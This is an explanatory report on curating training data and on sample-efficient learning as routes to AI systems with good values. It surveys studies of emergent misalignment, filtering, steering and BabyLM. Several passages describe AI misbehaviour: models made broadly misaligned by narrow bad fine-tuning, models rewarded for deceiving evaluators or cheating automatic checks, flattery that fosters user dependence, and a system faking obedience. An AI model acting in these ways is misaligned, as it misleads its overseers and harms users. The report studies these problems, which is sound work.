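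Subliminal learning is a danger only when a model produces or scores the training material, so a collection of human writing would avoid it. But many curated collections contain a lot of machine-written text, about 10 trillion tokens in K2-Horizon's case. A curator who commissions text from a language model therefore has to vet the model as well as the text. The effect may also be narrower than it looks. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on instead of the whole network. If that is right, the risk is lower for a model trained from scratch. Askin and colleagues also used LoRA, so their results don't settle whether the effect depends on it.

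Testing the finished model may not catch what readers of the training data miss. *Knowingly Wrong* describes a study by Dubiński and colleagues in which diluting the harmful examples with other data, or fine-tuning on harmless data afterwards, hid the misalignment from general tests, but it remained on prompts that resembled the harmful examples. Developers also cannot use one list of dangerous examples for every model. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* reports that models broadly agree on which examples are harmful, but that the most influential examples differ between model families and sizes.

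### Whether earlier training prepares the ground

Nearly all of these experiments started with models already trained on much of the web, so the results might not apply to a model trained from scratch on a small, screened set.

One common explanation of emergent misalignment suggests that screening the pretraining data would prevent it. According to this explanation, which *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) summarises, a model learns a range of characters in pretraining. Insecure code fits a malicious or sarcastic character better than a competent assistant, so fine-tuning on such code moves the model towards that character. A model pretrained without any text about malicious people would have no such character to move towards.

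Nadaf found a small set of directions in the internal activity of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct that influence whether it gives misaligned answers. They came from comparing the model's activity as it processed the same answers twice, once with the speaker described as dangerously reckless and once as careful. The directions were similar across four unrelated subjects. Blocking them during fine-tuning on bad data reduced misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero, while blocking random directions changed nothing. Adding them to the original model, without any fine-tuning, produced misaligned answers up to 45.4 per cent of the time. But blocking them also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, which makes the prevention less impressive. Because the model had already been through post-training, the experiment can't show which training stage created the directions.

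*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) looked for the origin of similar features in the training text by searching a million web documents for those most closely related to the features. It found stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs that a model had written from the same content did. Stories about villains may therefore teach a model what such characters are like without making it act like them.

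Tice and colleagues came closest to a direct test. They took four models that differed only in the text about AI in their pretraining data, and fine-tuned them on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless sports advice. All four became misaligned, and no pretraining mixture consistently protected better than the others. The filtered model, for example, generated a statement that men should hold most decision-making power. But the filter had removed only text about AI and menacing machines, so the training data still contained plenty of sexism and human villains. The result is evidence that removing one topic is not enough, but it provides little evidence about a training set with no cruelty in it at all.

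Askin and colleagues trained small models from scratch on text in an artificial language, with no villains in it. Every question had two valid answers, and they arbitrarily called one aligned and the other misaligned. They pretrained a model on a mixture of both, fine-tuned it to give only aligned answers, and then trained it for a few steps on misaligned answers to one type of question on one topic. The model began to give misaligned answers on other topics too, so this kind of spread doesn't require knowledge of evil.

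Pretraining still affected how far misalignment spread. On the hardest type of question, the rate of misaligned answers on other topics rose from about 7 to 15 per cent as the share of misaligned answers in pretraining rose from 32.5 to 100 per cent. On the easiest type, it stayed between 15 and 18 per cent. The comparison does not include a model pretrained without any misaligned answers, which is the case most relevant to small, screened training sets. Askin and colleagues also found that misalignment spread less on types of question the model had learned poorly. A model trained on very little text might therefore show less spread partly because it had learned less of everything.

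*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) rejects the explanation based on characters. It finds that misbehaviour after fine-tuning is largely predictable from how similar a test question is to the fine-tuning data, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and evil answers. This helps screening, because a developer could predict where a bad lesson will show up. But the distances are measured between the original model's internal representations, which come from its earlier training. Under either explanation, what a model has already learned helps determine what a new example teaches it. At most, a small, clean set might limit the damage, and no experiment here tested that on a capable model.

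### Respectable text has its own outlook

Some researchers have trained models mainly on text that most curators would consider respectable. An early example was Microsoft's phi series, which included phi-1.5, a small model trained mostly on synthetic text in the style of textbooks. *Textbooks Are All You Need II* (2023) reports that phi-1.5 produced less toxic and biased output, though still some, and attributes the improvement to the absence of web data. Toxicity is also a weak test of a model's values, since polite text can still recommend something terrible.

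Models trained on historical text show more clearly that polite text can carry unwanted values. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, describe a model with 13 billion weights trained on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931. They warn that it "reflects the culture and values of the texts" and can offend its users. Luo and colleagues give a similar warning about their model, TypewriterLM. *Fine-Tuned LLMs are "Time Capsules"* (2025) provides measurements rather than warnings. It describes language models fine-tuned on novels from each decade between the 1950s and the 2010s, using 593 books in all, few enough for one person to read. The portrayal of women in leadership roles rose from 8 per cent in the output of the 1950s models to 22 per cent in that of the 2010s models.

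Screening can only remove what the screener recognises as bad. Nearly 98 per cent of TypewriterLM's text came from books in Harvard's library, and a careful reader in 1913 would presumably have approved most of it, including opinions about race and sex that many readers now find repugnant. Today's curators must have blind spots too. Choosing reputable sources can also narrow a model's outlook. Res Obscura's *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?* notes that the characters talkie adopts tend to be physicians, journalists and gentlemen, often in London, much like the people who were publishing in English at the time. Women and others whom publishers excluded are harder to find.

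The same projects show that even a simple rule is hard to enforce. Whether a document dates from before 1913 is a factual question, far easier to answer than whether it is morally sound. Yet some information about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 reached TypewriterLM. Luo and colleagues traced these leaks to long-running publications that the catalogue listed under the year they began, which let later volumes through. Information about the United Nations and the division of Germany likewise reached Talkie. These errors were conspicuous, but Luo and colleagues point out that modern social values could also have leaked in and would be much harder to detect, since someone would have to think of the right questions and then judge the answers.

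Modern influence can also return after pretraining. Levine and colleagues used one Claude model to judge talkie's answers during reinforcement learning and another to hold practice conversations with it. After this process, an earlier version of talkie spoke in lists, like a modern web article. Luo and colleagues were stricter, allowing only answers built from the words of a historical passage plus a short list of function words. A developer with a clean pretraining set would need to be just as strict about all later training.

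### Removing knowledge and removing values

Filtering works much better when the target is knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep models from learning biology that could help someone make a weapon. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens, with and without the relevant text. One filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a blocklist, about 8 per cent of the pretraining documents. Another passed some of the flagged documents to a small classifier, which kept those it judged harmless. Filtering used less than 1 per cent as much computing power as training.

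The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general knowledge, but no better than chance on one version of the test of dangerous biology. When O'Brien and colleagues trained them on the missing material for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, the filtered models resisted learning it for more than ten times as long as models that relied on post-training safeguards. However, a filtered model could still use the dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt.

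Filtering has been less effective against unwanted conduct than against dangerous knowledge. A model cannot recite a laboratory procedure that it has never read, and the procedure appears in few documents. Rudeness, deceit and compliance with a bad request don't require such precise information, and a model can piece them together from ordinary text. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this difference explains why their filter succeeded while attempts to filter out toxic text had mixed results, sometimes leaving models less robust to attack than unfiltered ones. This is a hypothesis, but the experiments by Tice and colleagues fit it well. Removing text about AI lowered their model's misalignment rate by only about a third and did not protect it against fine-tuning on bad advice. Both teams used models of the same size and started from the same unfiltered baseline.

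So developers have good reason to screen the training text if they worry that a model will help to build a weapon, but much less if they worry that it will lie.

### When bad text makes correction easier

Removing toxic text from training data can make a model harder to correct later. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, trained versions of OLMo-1B, a small open model, on about 20 billion tokens of cleaned web text. For some versions, they added text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, in amounts up to 25 per cent of the total. They then tried various ways of making the models less toxic. The table gives the models' toxicity scores out of 100 on prompts that included hostile statements about minorities.

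| Correction | Cleaned text only | With 10 per cent 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Prompt asking for respectful answers | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Preference tuning | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Before correction, the model trained with 4chan text was more toxic than the one trained only on cleaned text. After every kind of correction it was less toxic, though only slightly with supervised fine-tuning. The first column also weakens the case for clean data, because the model trained only on cleaned text still scored 41 when the prompt was hostile, and most of the corrections barely helped.

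The biggest gains came from steering, which means changing a model's internal activity while it writes. A network represents many concepts as directions in the space of its activity, and because it has more concepts than dimensions, the directions overlap. Li, Chen and colleagues measure the entanglement of concept *i* as its largest overlap with any other,

*E*ᵢ = max |**v**ᵢ · **v**ⱼ| over all *j* ≠ *i*

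where each **v** is a direction of length 1. Suppose that a developer pushes the activity a distance α away from toxicity. Its component along any other direction **v**ⱼ then changes by α times the overlap between the two. If the overlap is 0.8, a push of 10 units against toxicity also moves the other concept by 8, and the model gets worse at something unrelated.

In a toy network, Li, Chen and colleagues found that a concept rare in the training data was more entangled than the others, and that adding examples of it brought its entanglement down towards the average. Steering the full models followed the same pattern. Weak steering left the model trained with 4chan text less toxic than strong steering left the model trained without it, and harmed prediction of ordinary text less (an average penalty of 2.65 against 2.88). Removing toxicity cleanly seems to require a model that represents toxicity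 distinctly.

With more than 10 per cent 4chan text, steering became less effective again. Even at 10 per cent, strong steering raised the penalty to 3.23, a serious loss of ability. The results undermine the assumption that the cleanest training set gives the best-behaved model after post-training. But they don't justify adding examples of treachery to training data and hoping to steer the model away from it, because the models were tiny by current standards and abusive language is much easier to recognise than deception or a desire for power.

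Bad training text can be corrected instead of kept or deleted. Epifano (2026), in *Correct, Don't Delete*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on a mixture of bad medical advice and ordinary chat, and compared two ways of handling a quarter of the bad examples. Deleting them had little measurable effect on emergent misalignment, while replacing them with correct answers to the same questions reduced it by about a third. Rewording the bad advice showed no clear benefit, so the reduction apparently came from the correction. Three quarters of the bad examples remained in both cases, so the experiment tested imperfect screening, which is the only kind available for a large collection.

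*Selective Generalization* (Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues, 2025) found that mixing examples of aligned behaviour into the training data was not enough to prevent misalignment. Penalising the model for changing its responses to those examples worked better, but that method needs a well-behaved model to start from, which a developer training from scratch on a small set does not yet have.

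## How much less data a learner can manage with

If a model needed only about as much language as a child does, people could read and check all of its training text. Leading language models need far more, and researchers disagree about how much of the difference comes from the way these models learn.

### The gap and the objections to it

Patel estimates in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (June 2026) that a person who hears and reads 2,000 words an hour takes in about 200 million tokens by adulthood. Leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, at least 50,000 times as many. The estimate for people may be too high. According to the counts that Warstadt and colleagues used to set the BabyLM limits, children encounter 2 to 7 million words a year, or at most 126 million by age 18.

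Some of the extra text is needed because a leading model covers more languages, laws and branches of science than any one person. But Patel argues that adding a single skill to an already trained model also takes a lot of data. Companies hire hundreds of experts to write examples and marking schemes for tasks as narrow as tidying up Word documents, and in reinforcement learning a model may attempt each task hundreds or thousands of times. Patel's evidence is mostly data companies' job listings, which show what developers buy but not how little data a model could learn from.

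A post on the online forum LessWrong, *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* (2026), argues in reply that most of the gap comes from unfair comparisons. A new network starts with random weights, while a teenager learning to drive has had sixteen years of practice at seeing and moving. The post cites an experiment by Dubey and colleagues in which people played a simple video game after the researchers had disguised its familiar objects. Players finished the original game in less than two minutes but took more than twenty to finish the disguised version, so their speed on the original evidently came largely from prior knowledge.

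The human genome is too small to hold that knowledge in the form of a trained network. Its roughly 3 billion base pairs fit in less than a gigabyte, while the weights of a leading model take up terabytes. This counts against the view that evolution supplied the knowledge and was, in effect, humanity's pretraining. Patel thinks evolution more likely found good settings and objectives for learning, and the LessWrong post agrees that appealing to evolution does not settle the question.

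Sensory data is another candidate explanation. The post estimates that a 12-year-old's eyes have delivered about 300 terabytes, some fifteen times the information in 40 trillion tokens of text. Patel puts all of a person's sensory input up to adulthood at tens to hundreds of billions of tokens, which is thousands of times less, so these estimates are too uncertain to tell us much. Blind people provide better evidence. Steven Byrnes, a researcher who commented on the post, roughly estimates that vision supplies more than 99 per cent of sensory data, yet people born blind are about as capable as anyone else at whatever doesn't require sight. This counts heavily against the volume of sensory data as the explanation, but blind children also act in the world and find out what happens, so learning from action remains a possible explanation.

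The post also points out that a trained model can learn very quickly from its prompt, without any change to its weights, which researchers call in-context learning. It will often pick up a new notation from one example, or use an unfamiliar programming library after reading the instructions once. So a trained model can be very data-efficient even though its training was not. But a developer who wants people to read all the training text needs the training itself to be data-efficient.

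Byrnes doubts that fairer comparisons would close the gap. If they did, a developer could give an existing general-purpose learning algorithm the equivalent of 18 years of videos, books and virtual worlds, add 30 hours of driving, and get a competent driver, which would be far easier than what self-driving companies do. The post's author saw about a 60 per cent chance that a much larger version of an existing system, EfficientZero V2, could learn to drive as well as a person from around two years of varied driving. That version would need over a thousand times more memory than a Tesla's computer has.

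EfficientZero V2 learns a model of its environment and plans inside that model. After about two hours of play on each of 26 Atari games, it beat the human score on 15, although on nine games people still beat every deep-learning method in the comparison. It needs little real experience because it does a lot of computation on each piece of experience. Byrnes objects that imagined practice should still count in comparisons with people, because someone who plays through a game in their head is using time they could have spent taking in something new.

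### What a bigger network can save

The brain has 100 to 150 trillion synapses, at least ten times as many as the estimated number of weights in a leading model, and larger networks need less data to reach a given level of performance. A scaling law, which is a formula fitted to the results of many training runs, indicates how far that can go. The one Patel uses comes from DeepMind's "Chinchilla" paper of 2022:

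*L*(*N*, *D*) = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

Here *L* is the average penalty for predicting new text, *N* is the number of weights, and *D* is the number of training tokens. *E* is the part of the penalty that no model can avoid, because text is never fully predictable. The second term is what the network's limited size adds to the penalty, and the third is what limited data adds. *A*, *B*, α and β are constants that researchers estimate from the training runs.

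The computing power needed for training is roughly proportional to *N* times *D*. Suppose that a developer has chosen the best balance for a fixed amount of it. Making the network 1 per cent bigger and the data 1 per cent smaller would then bring no benefit, because the saving in the second term, α per cent of that term, would exactly match the loss in the third, β per cent of that one:

α · *A*/*N*^α = β · *B*/*D*^β

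The size term is therefore β/α times the data term, and the two together come to (1 + β/α) · *B*/*D*^β. With unlimited weights the size term vanishes, so the data term can grow to that whole amount before the model gets any worse. If *D*′ is the smaller amount of data that is now enough,

*B*/*D*′^β = (1 + β/α) · *B*/*D*^β, and so *D*/*D*′ = (1 + β/α)^(1/β)

With the published values α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, this is 1.82 to the power 3.57, or about 8.5, which Patel rounds to 10. Changing the constants slightly changes the result little, since a β of 0.34 would give 7.7 and a β of 0.2 would give 10.1. Dividing a gap of 50,000 by 8.5 still leaves nearly 6,000.

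The saving depends more on the starting point. The Chinchilla balance is about 20 tokens per weight, but Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) note in *Pre-training under infinite compute* that developers who want a small model that is cheap to run may use 2,000. Such a model has a tenth of the weights and ten times the data of a balanced model trained with the same compute. Its size term is about 3.4 times its data term, and unlimited weights would cut the data it needs about 200-fold. Part of that saving comes from undoing the decision to use extra text. The largest models, which have about 5 trillion weights by Patel's estimate, would be at the 20-to-1 balance with 100 trillion tokens, so the 8.5-fold saving is more relevant to them.

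The calculation is good evidence that developers cannot reach human efficiency just by enlarging the networks they already use, but it sets no limit on learning in general. The constants come from one family of transformers trained mostly on a single pass through their text, and extending the formula to unlimited size goes far beyond any training run. Another architecture or training method would have its own constants, and modest changes in them could have large effects. Halving *B* alone would cut the data needed about twelvefold. Patel concludes that people are on a different scaling curve altogether. That would mean a better curve exists, but not that anyone knows how to build a machine that follows it.

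### Spending computation to save text

Kim and colleagues asked what a developer could achieve with unlimited computing power but only 200 million tokens of web text, which matches Patel's estimate for a person. The obvious methods were to train on the text more times and to give the network more weights. Both soon made the network fit the training text too closely and get worse at predicting new text. A network with 1.4 billion weights did worse than one with 600 million.

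The remedy was weight decay, a standard technique that pulls a network's weights towards zero during training to discourage memorising. The best setting for the biggest networks was about 30 times as strong as usual, and with it larger networks again did better than smaller ones. The team then added ensembling, which meant training several networks separately on the same text, each with its own random starting weights and text order, and averaging their predictions. The table shows how many times more text the standard method would have needed to match each result.

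| Method | Largest models trained | Projected limit |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated passes and strong weight decay, one network | 2.09 | 2.29 |
| Repeated passes and strong weight decay, ensemble | 3.75 | 5.17 |

The headline figure of 5.17 is the team's extrapolation from fitted curves to an unlimited number of networks of unlimited size. It already includes the benefit of size, so multiplying it by the 8.5 above would count that benefit twice. The 3.75 comes from five networks with 1.4 billion weights each, which together have about 700 times as many weights as the Chinchilla balance would give for so little text. A developer would not have to keep running them all. When the team trained one small network on text generated by an ensemble of eight, the small network retained 83 per cent of the ensemble's advantage.

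Experiments with up to 1.6 billion tokens suggested that the saving stays about the same as the amount of text grows. At that rate, a gap of 50,000 would shrink to about 10,000. The method saved more when Kim and colleagues used it to teach mathematics to a Llama model with 3 billion weights. An ensemble of eight copies, trained on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text, averaged 40.6 per cent on three tests, while one copy trained in the usual way on 73 billion tokens averaged 39.2. But the Llama model had already been fully pretrained, so the result shows that a developer can add to a large model with little additional text and doesn't establish how much a new model needs.

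### The BabyLM challenges

Since 2023, the annual BabyLM competition has set other researchers the same problem, limiting training data to 100 million words in one track and 10 million in another. ELC-BERT won both tracks in the first year. The model learns by filling in hidden words from the text on either side, and each of its layers receives a weighted mixture of the outputs of all earlier layers. Trained on 100 million words, it scored 0.74 overall, compared with 0.71 for Llama 2, a model with 70 billion weights that Meta had trained on 2 trillion tokens.

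That result is less impressive than it sounds. ELC-BERT and Llama 2 scored almost the same (0.85 and 0.84) on BLiMP, a grammar test in which a model should give a higher probability to the correct sentence in each pair. On a set of language-understanding tasks, Llama 2 led by 0.84 to 0.78, even though ELC-BERT was fine-tuned for those tasks and Llama 2 was only given examples in its prompt.

Most of ELC-BERT's lead came from a test of inductive bias. A model trains on sentences that fit two rules equally well, a superficial one such as "contains the word *the*" and a grammatical one such as "contains an adjective", and then has to classify sentences on which the rules disagree. Scores run from −1 for a model that always follows the superficial rule to 1 for one that always follows the grammatical rule. ELC-BERT scored 0.47 and Llama 2 scored 0.26. This is probably the most encouraging BabyLM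 result for anyone hoping that a better-designed learner would draw the right lesson from ambiguous examples, though it concerns grammar and not values. ELC-BERT used less text but not less computing, since it read the 100 million words more than 450 times and the 10 million more than 2,000 times.

*Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) reports that GPT-BERT, which learns both by filling in hidden words and by predicting the next one, won both text tracks. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) points out that only a third of its training text came from the organisers' collection. Another third came from educational web pages, and the rest from Cosmopedia, a set of textbook-style passages and stories written by a large language model. GPT-BERT kept to a human-scale word count, but it learned partly from the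 output of a model trained on far more text.

In 2025 the BabyLM organisers limited entrants to about ten passes through the text. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, explain that hundreds of repetitions are nothing like how children learn and favour teams with more computers. The winner on language tasks in the 100-million-word track scored 58.4, while the best GPT-BERT baseline retrained by the organisers scored 63.0. The winner in the 10-million-word track beat its baseline by one point. In a new track, larger models could correct or score the learner's writing, but results were generally lower than in the 100-million-word track.

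The 2026 challenge keeps both word limits and adds a track for English, Dutch and Chinese (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026, *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*). BabyLM now supplies detoxified versions of its two English collections, so entrants can combine a small training set with some screening of its content.

Many entrants have tried to save data with a curriculum, ordering the text from easy to hard. In 2023, 13 of the 31 teams did so, sorting sentences by length, word frequency, grammatical complexity, or how hard they were for another model to predict. Most saw no consistent improvement, and neither did a team that compared a range of curricula under careful controls. In 2024, curricula had a slightly negative effect, though it was not statistically significant. They were again the most popular approach in 2025, and again did worse than changes to the architecture or the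 training objective.

Letting the model's progress guide its training has worked better than ordering the data by hand. The 2025 winner in the 10-million-word track chose which words to hide by how poorly the model was currently predicting them. Bazin and colleagues count this as a sort of curriculum, and conclude that such methods have a substantial effect while ordering by hand does not consistently help. People's judgment of which sentences are easy seems to be a poor guide to the order in which a network should train on them. These results concern skill, but order may matter more for values. In experiments by Tice and colleagues, documents about AI had a much larger effect on the base model when the team added them at the end of training than when it spread them throughout.

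### Structured data in place of text

A network might need less text if it first learned general skills, such as keeping track of nested clauses, from artificial data, which researchers call pre-pretraining. One kind of data consists of brackets of many types, each of which must eventually close, as in ([()][]). Another comes from neural cellular automata, grids of symbols that change step by step under a hidden rule, so a network has to work out the rule to predict the next grid. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* cites a study by Lee and colleagues in which 160 million tokens of such grids prepared a network for language better than 1.6 billion tokens of web text did.

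Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Pre-Pretraining*, tested this more strictly. They first repeated one of Lee's experiments on a model with 400 million weights. Perplexity, a standard measure of prediction error, improved by 5.4 per cent, similar to Lee's result. They then changed only the size of the random numbers used as starting values for the token representations. This improved the model without pre-pretraining by 9.0 per cent, and the grids no longer gave an advantage. Much of the reported benefit apparently came from making up for poor starting values.

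Pre-pretraining still helped when text was very scarce and the artificial data was used in addition to it. With 50 or 100 million tokens of ordinary text, both brackets and grids improved on the best model without them. With a billion tokens, they no longer helped. When the artificial data had to share a fixed amount of computation with ordinary text, it never improved prediction of new text. Even with only 100 million tokens of ordinary text, repeating that text worked better than using any of the computation on artificial data. Brackets and grids also didn't help in the longest run, with 881 million weights and 50 billion tokens.

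Forgetting may be part of the reason. The networks began to lose their skill at the artificial data as soon as the language training started. Mixing in the artificial data throughout training preserved the skill but did not significantly improve their predictions of ordinary text.

Artificial structure can thus give a network a useful inductive bias when it is trained on about as many words as a child encounters, but with more real text the network soon learns the same bias or a better one. These experiments tested structure only as training material. A system that keeps explicit rules or a knowledge base while it runs might reduce the text needed in ways that pre-pretraining cannot.

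### What small-data models still cannot do

Wilcox et al. (2025), the organisers of the first BabyLM challenge, conclude that a model can learn robust grammatical patterns from a human-scale collection of text, though not yet in a way that resembles how children learn. Bazin and colleagues are more sceptical. GPT-BERT, the most accurate model in their review on the BLiMP grammar test, scores 81 per cent with 10 million words of training data and 86 per cent with 100 million. Individual people score close to 90 per cent, and their pooled answers reach 96 per cent. By the age of five, after hearing about 50 million words, children process grammar much as adults do.

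The average also doesn't show failures that training on more text has not fixed. To turn "The boy who is smiling is happy" into a question, an English speaker moves the second "is" to the front because it belongs to the main clause. GPT-2 models trained on 10 to 50 million words scored barely above chance on tests of question formation, whatever the text contained.

Models trained on little data are also weak in knowledge of the world. The best entry in the 2024 challenge scored 58.4 per cent on a test of everyday and social knowledge where guessing would score 50. Charpentier and colleagues also highlight a study by Askari and colleagues, which found that models trained on 100 million words are much worse than children at noticing when a speaker breaks the ordinary rules of conversation. An assistant needs both abilities to work out what someone is asking for, let alone what they would object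 to.

Small-data models also lack the in-context learning that makes large models look so efficient. The organisers of the 2025 challenge considered testing entries with prompts instead of fine-tuning them, but concluded that a model trained on only 100 million words cannot reliably learn from examples in a prompt. They cite earlier evidence that the mechanism behind this ability develops only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training.

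## Whether learning from fewer examples would make values generalise better

If someone built a learner that needed as little data as a child, its makers could read everything it learned from, but they would still have to rely on it in situations that none of the material covered. Sutskever suggested that whatever lets a learner manage with few examples might also make its values generalise correctly to such situations. He did not argue for this in detail, but others have given reasons for and against it.

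### The hopeful argument

A comment on *The bitter lesson is wrong*, a forum post that defends building human knowledge into AI, contains the core of the argument. A learner has to guess what lies between its examples. The better it guesses, the further apart the examples can be and the fewer it needs. The commenter infers that such a learner could also go further beyond its examples before it went wrong, and calls sample efficiency "another way of framing robust off-distribution behavior, the core problem of alignment", where "off-distribution" means in situations unlike those in training.

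For example, a network that has seen only forks with three and five tines must interpolate to recognise a fork with four, and extrapolate to recognise one with two. Someone who knows what forks are for can recognise both. An assistant that understood honesty equally well would presumably know that misleading charts are dishonest, even if all its examples of dishonesty were sentences.

As an example, the post's author describes translating Korean songs while knowing only a phrase or two of Korean, by looking up words and short phrases in Google Translate. The author judged the results far better than Google's translations of the same songs, and credits general knowledge, such as what nouns and verbs do and what a person would be likely to say in a song. But that knowledge came from a lifetime among people. A machine that learned just as fast for some other reason would not necessarily guess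 what a singer meant, or what a user would object to.

*How much alignment data will we need in the long run?*, another forum post, also points out that developers who need a lot of data to teach a system how to behave have to delegate the work, check its quality and guard against people who introduce errors on purpose. One commenter mentions that Google employs thousands of raters to assess its search results and trains them to follow a 200-page handbook. If they needed little data, developers could examine every example closely and perhaps involve the public in choosing the examples.

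Examining the examples more closely would catch careless mistakes, but it would help less with examples that are too hard for people to judge, such as a long plan with a well-hidden flaw. According to the post, these are especially worrying because they reward a model for deceiving its evaluators and become more common as models become more capable.

### Where the missing information comes from

A textbook result in learning theory shows how a learner can get by with fewer examples. Suppose that it chooses from a finite set *H* of rules, called its hypothesis class, each of which sorts actions into acceptable and unacceptable. It sees *m* randomly drawn examples with correct labels and picks any rule that agrees with all of them. A rule that is wrong in more than a fraction ε of cases agrees with one random example with probability less than 1 − ε, and with all *m* with probability less than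 (1 − ε)^*m*, which is at most e^(−ε*m*). There are at most |*H*| such bad rules, so the probability that any of them fits all the examples is at most |*H*|e^(−ε*m*). To keep this below a chosen level δ, it is enough to have

*m* ≥ (ln|*H*| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

Suppose developers want to be 95 per cent confident (δ = 0.05) that the rule is wrong in at most 1 per cent of cases (ε = 0.01). About 69,600 examples are enough if the class contains 2^1000 rules, and about 1,700 if it contains only 2^20. At ten minutes an example, one person could check the smaller set in about seven weeks and the larger one in nearly six years.

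The learner needs fewer examples only because its inductive bias rules out most of the rules in advance. Singling out one rule among 2^1000 takes 1,000 yes-or-no questions, while singling out one among 2^20 takes only 20. The learner's design therefore settles 980 of the 1,000 answers before it sees any examples. If those questions are about right and wrong, most of the learner's values come from its design, and people who carefully check its examples are checking only the remaining 20 answers.

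This would be fine if the design were right, but the bound does not guarantee that the smaller class contains the rule people want. If every rule in the class is wrong in more than 1 per cent of cases, probably none will fit all the examples, which at least gives a warning. But a rule that is wrong less often may fit them all, and the error would then go unnoticed. Suppose the class has no rule for honesty but has one for telling the truth whenever someone could check it, and the two differ in one training case in 10,000. A random set of 1,700 examples has an 84 per cent chance of containing no such case. For a set of 69,600, the chance is about 0.1 per cent.

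A learner that needs less data may see fewer of the rare cases that distinguish good values from a convenient substitute. Developers can correct for this by adding such cases, and they would have more time to do so with a small dataset, but they would have to know which cases matter.

The bound also assumes that the learner will face the same mix of cases in use as in training. If a company puts the assistant in charge of accounts that nobody audits, the cases that were one in 10,000 might become half of its work, and its error rate would rise from 0.01 per cent to 50 per cent. If the training mix contained no such cases, even unlimited data from it would not distinguish the two rules. A commenter on the post about alignment data wrote that "data doesn't specify generalization", because there are many ways to reach any given score on a training set, some good and some bad. *You Are What You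 Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) applies the same reasoning to neural networks. Two networks can perform equally well on the training set but compute their answers in essentially different ways, and so behave differently elsewhere. The paper concludes that standard testing cannot provide enough assurance of safety for widely deployed, generally intelligent systems.

When several rules fit the data, the learner's bias determines which one it learns. High sample efficiency is evidence that this bias suits the tasks on which efficiency was measured, such as predicting sentences or playing games, but the bias may not suit moral questions. A preference for simple rules might help with the example above, since "tell the truth" is simpler than "tell the truth when someone could check". But "say whatever wins approval" is also simple, and if the people who label the examples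 sometimes reward flattery, it fits their labels better than honesty does.

The commenter who equated sample efficiency with robust behaviour saw part of this difficulty. AlphaZero learned without any human games, so it is in one sense the extreme case of sample efficiency, but the commenter notes that it has nothing it needs to stay aligned with.

Sometimes people have not settled what the right answer is. *Value generalisation theory of change* describes "model splintering", in which a goal is no longer clearly defined because a new understanding of the world has replaced the one in which it was stated. Nobody can define suffering rigorously for all possible futures, but people know what "prevent human suffering" means in typical situations and have some intuition about how to extend it to new ones. A learner would need to share that intuition or predict it accurately, and learning from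 fewer examples does not guarantee either.

### Correcting beliefs and correcting goals

Some alignment researchers think that a general ability to learn well from little data probably exists, but would improve a system's skills and not its values. Their main reason is that the world corrects mistaken beliefs but not mistaken goals.

Suppose a model learns from a quirk in its training data that the answers to logarithm problems nearly always begin with 2. Later it uses logarithms to simulate a suspension bridge, and its results contradict each other or the program that depends on them fails. A capable model will look for the error and eventually find it, even if its developers don't know about the quirk, because it must fix the error to complete the simulation.

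Suppose the people who rate the model's answers score flattery a little too highly. The model learns to value seeming kind, and also to value making people psychologically dependent on it. If it later notices the second tendency, it has no failed calculation to show that something is wrong. It can judge the tendency only by its existing values, which include that tendency. It might equally decide to drop the flattery or the kindness.

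Training has a similar asymmetry between capability and values. Almost any task rewards general competence, even a badly designed one, because cheating an automatic check can also take skill and persistence. A task rewards good values only if someone designed it to, and otherwise they can lower the model's score. For example, a model that stopped in the middle of a maths problem to ask whether this was the best use of its time would score slightly worse than one that never did. Developers who misjudge what their training task rewards can therefore still get a more capable model, but it may not have the values they wanted.

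People learn from few examples, but their history does not suggest that this makes values generalise better. Natural selection gave them a surge of adrenaline that helps when they meet a tiger but hurts in a maths exam, so they learn to stay calm in exams. It also gave them a desire for sex, which used to lead to children, and they invented contraception. They compensate for the adrenaline because it interferes with what they want, but feel no need to correct the desire just because it no longer serves reproduction, the reason it evolved. The analogy is loose, because nobody could tell early humans what evolution was selecting for, whereas developers can tell a model what they intend.

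If this argument is right, greater sample efficiency could even widen the gap between skills and values. A system that could master a new job from a few examples would reach unfamiliar situations sooner, with whatever goals it already had. It might also learn more from each bad example. Emergent misalignment shows that existing models can already generalise broadly from narrow training data.

The argument assumes that a model does not already have the goal of holding the values its developers intended. A model with that goal would use evidence of their intentions to correct itself, much as it uses a failed simulation. Proponents accept this, but reply that someone first has to instil the goal precisely enough that it overrides the model's other goals.

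Sample efficiency may help most with teaching a single desire to do what people intend, which might take far fewer examples than teaching every value separately. According to the post on alignment data, once a model understands people well enough, the instruction to do what they intend contains very little information. One commenter worried that a system that understands the instruction before it learns to follow it may already have other goals, and could use its understanding to fake obedience. Rewarding good conduct from the start might build more genuine habits, but the system would learn them before it could understand their purpose.

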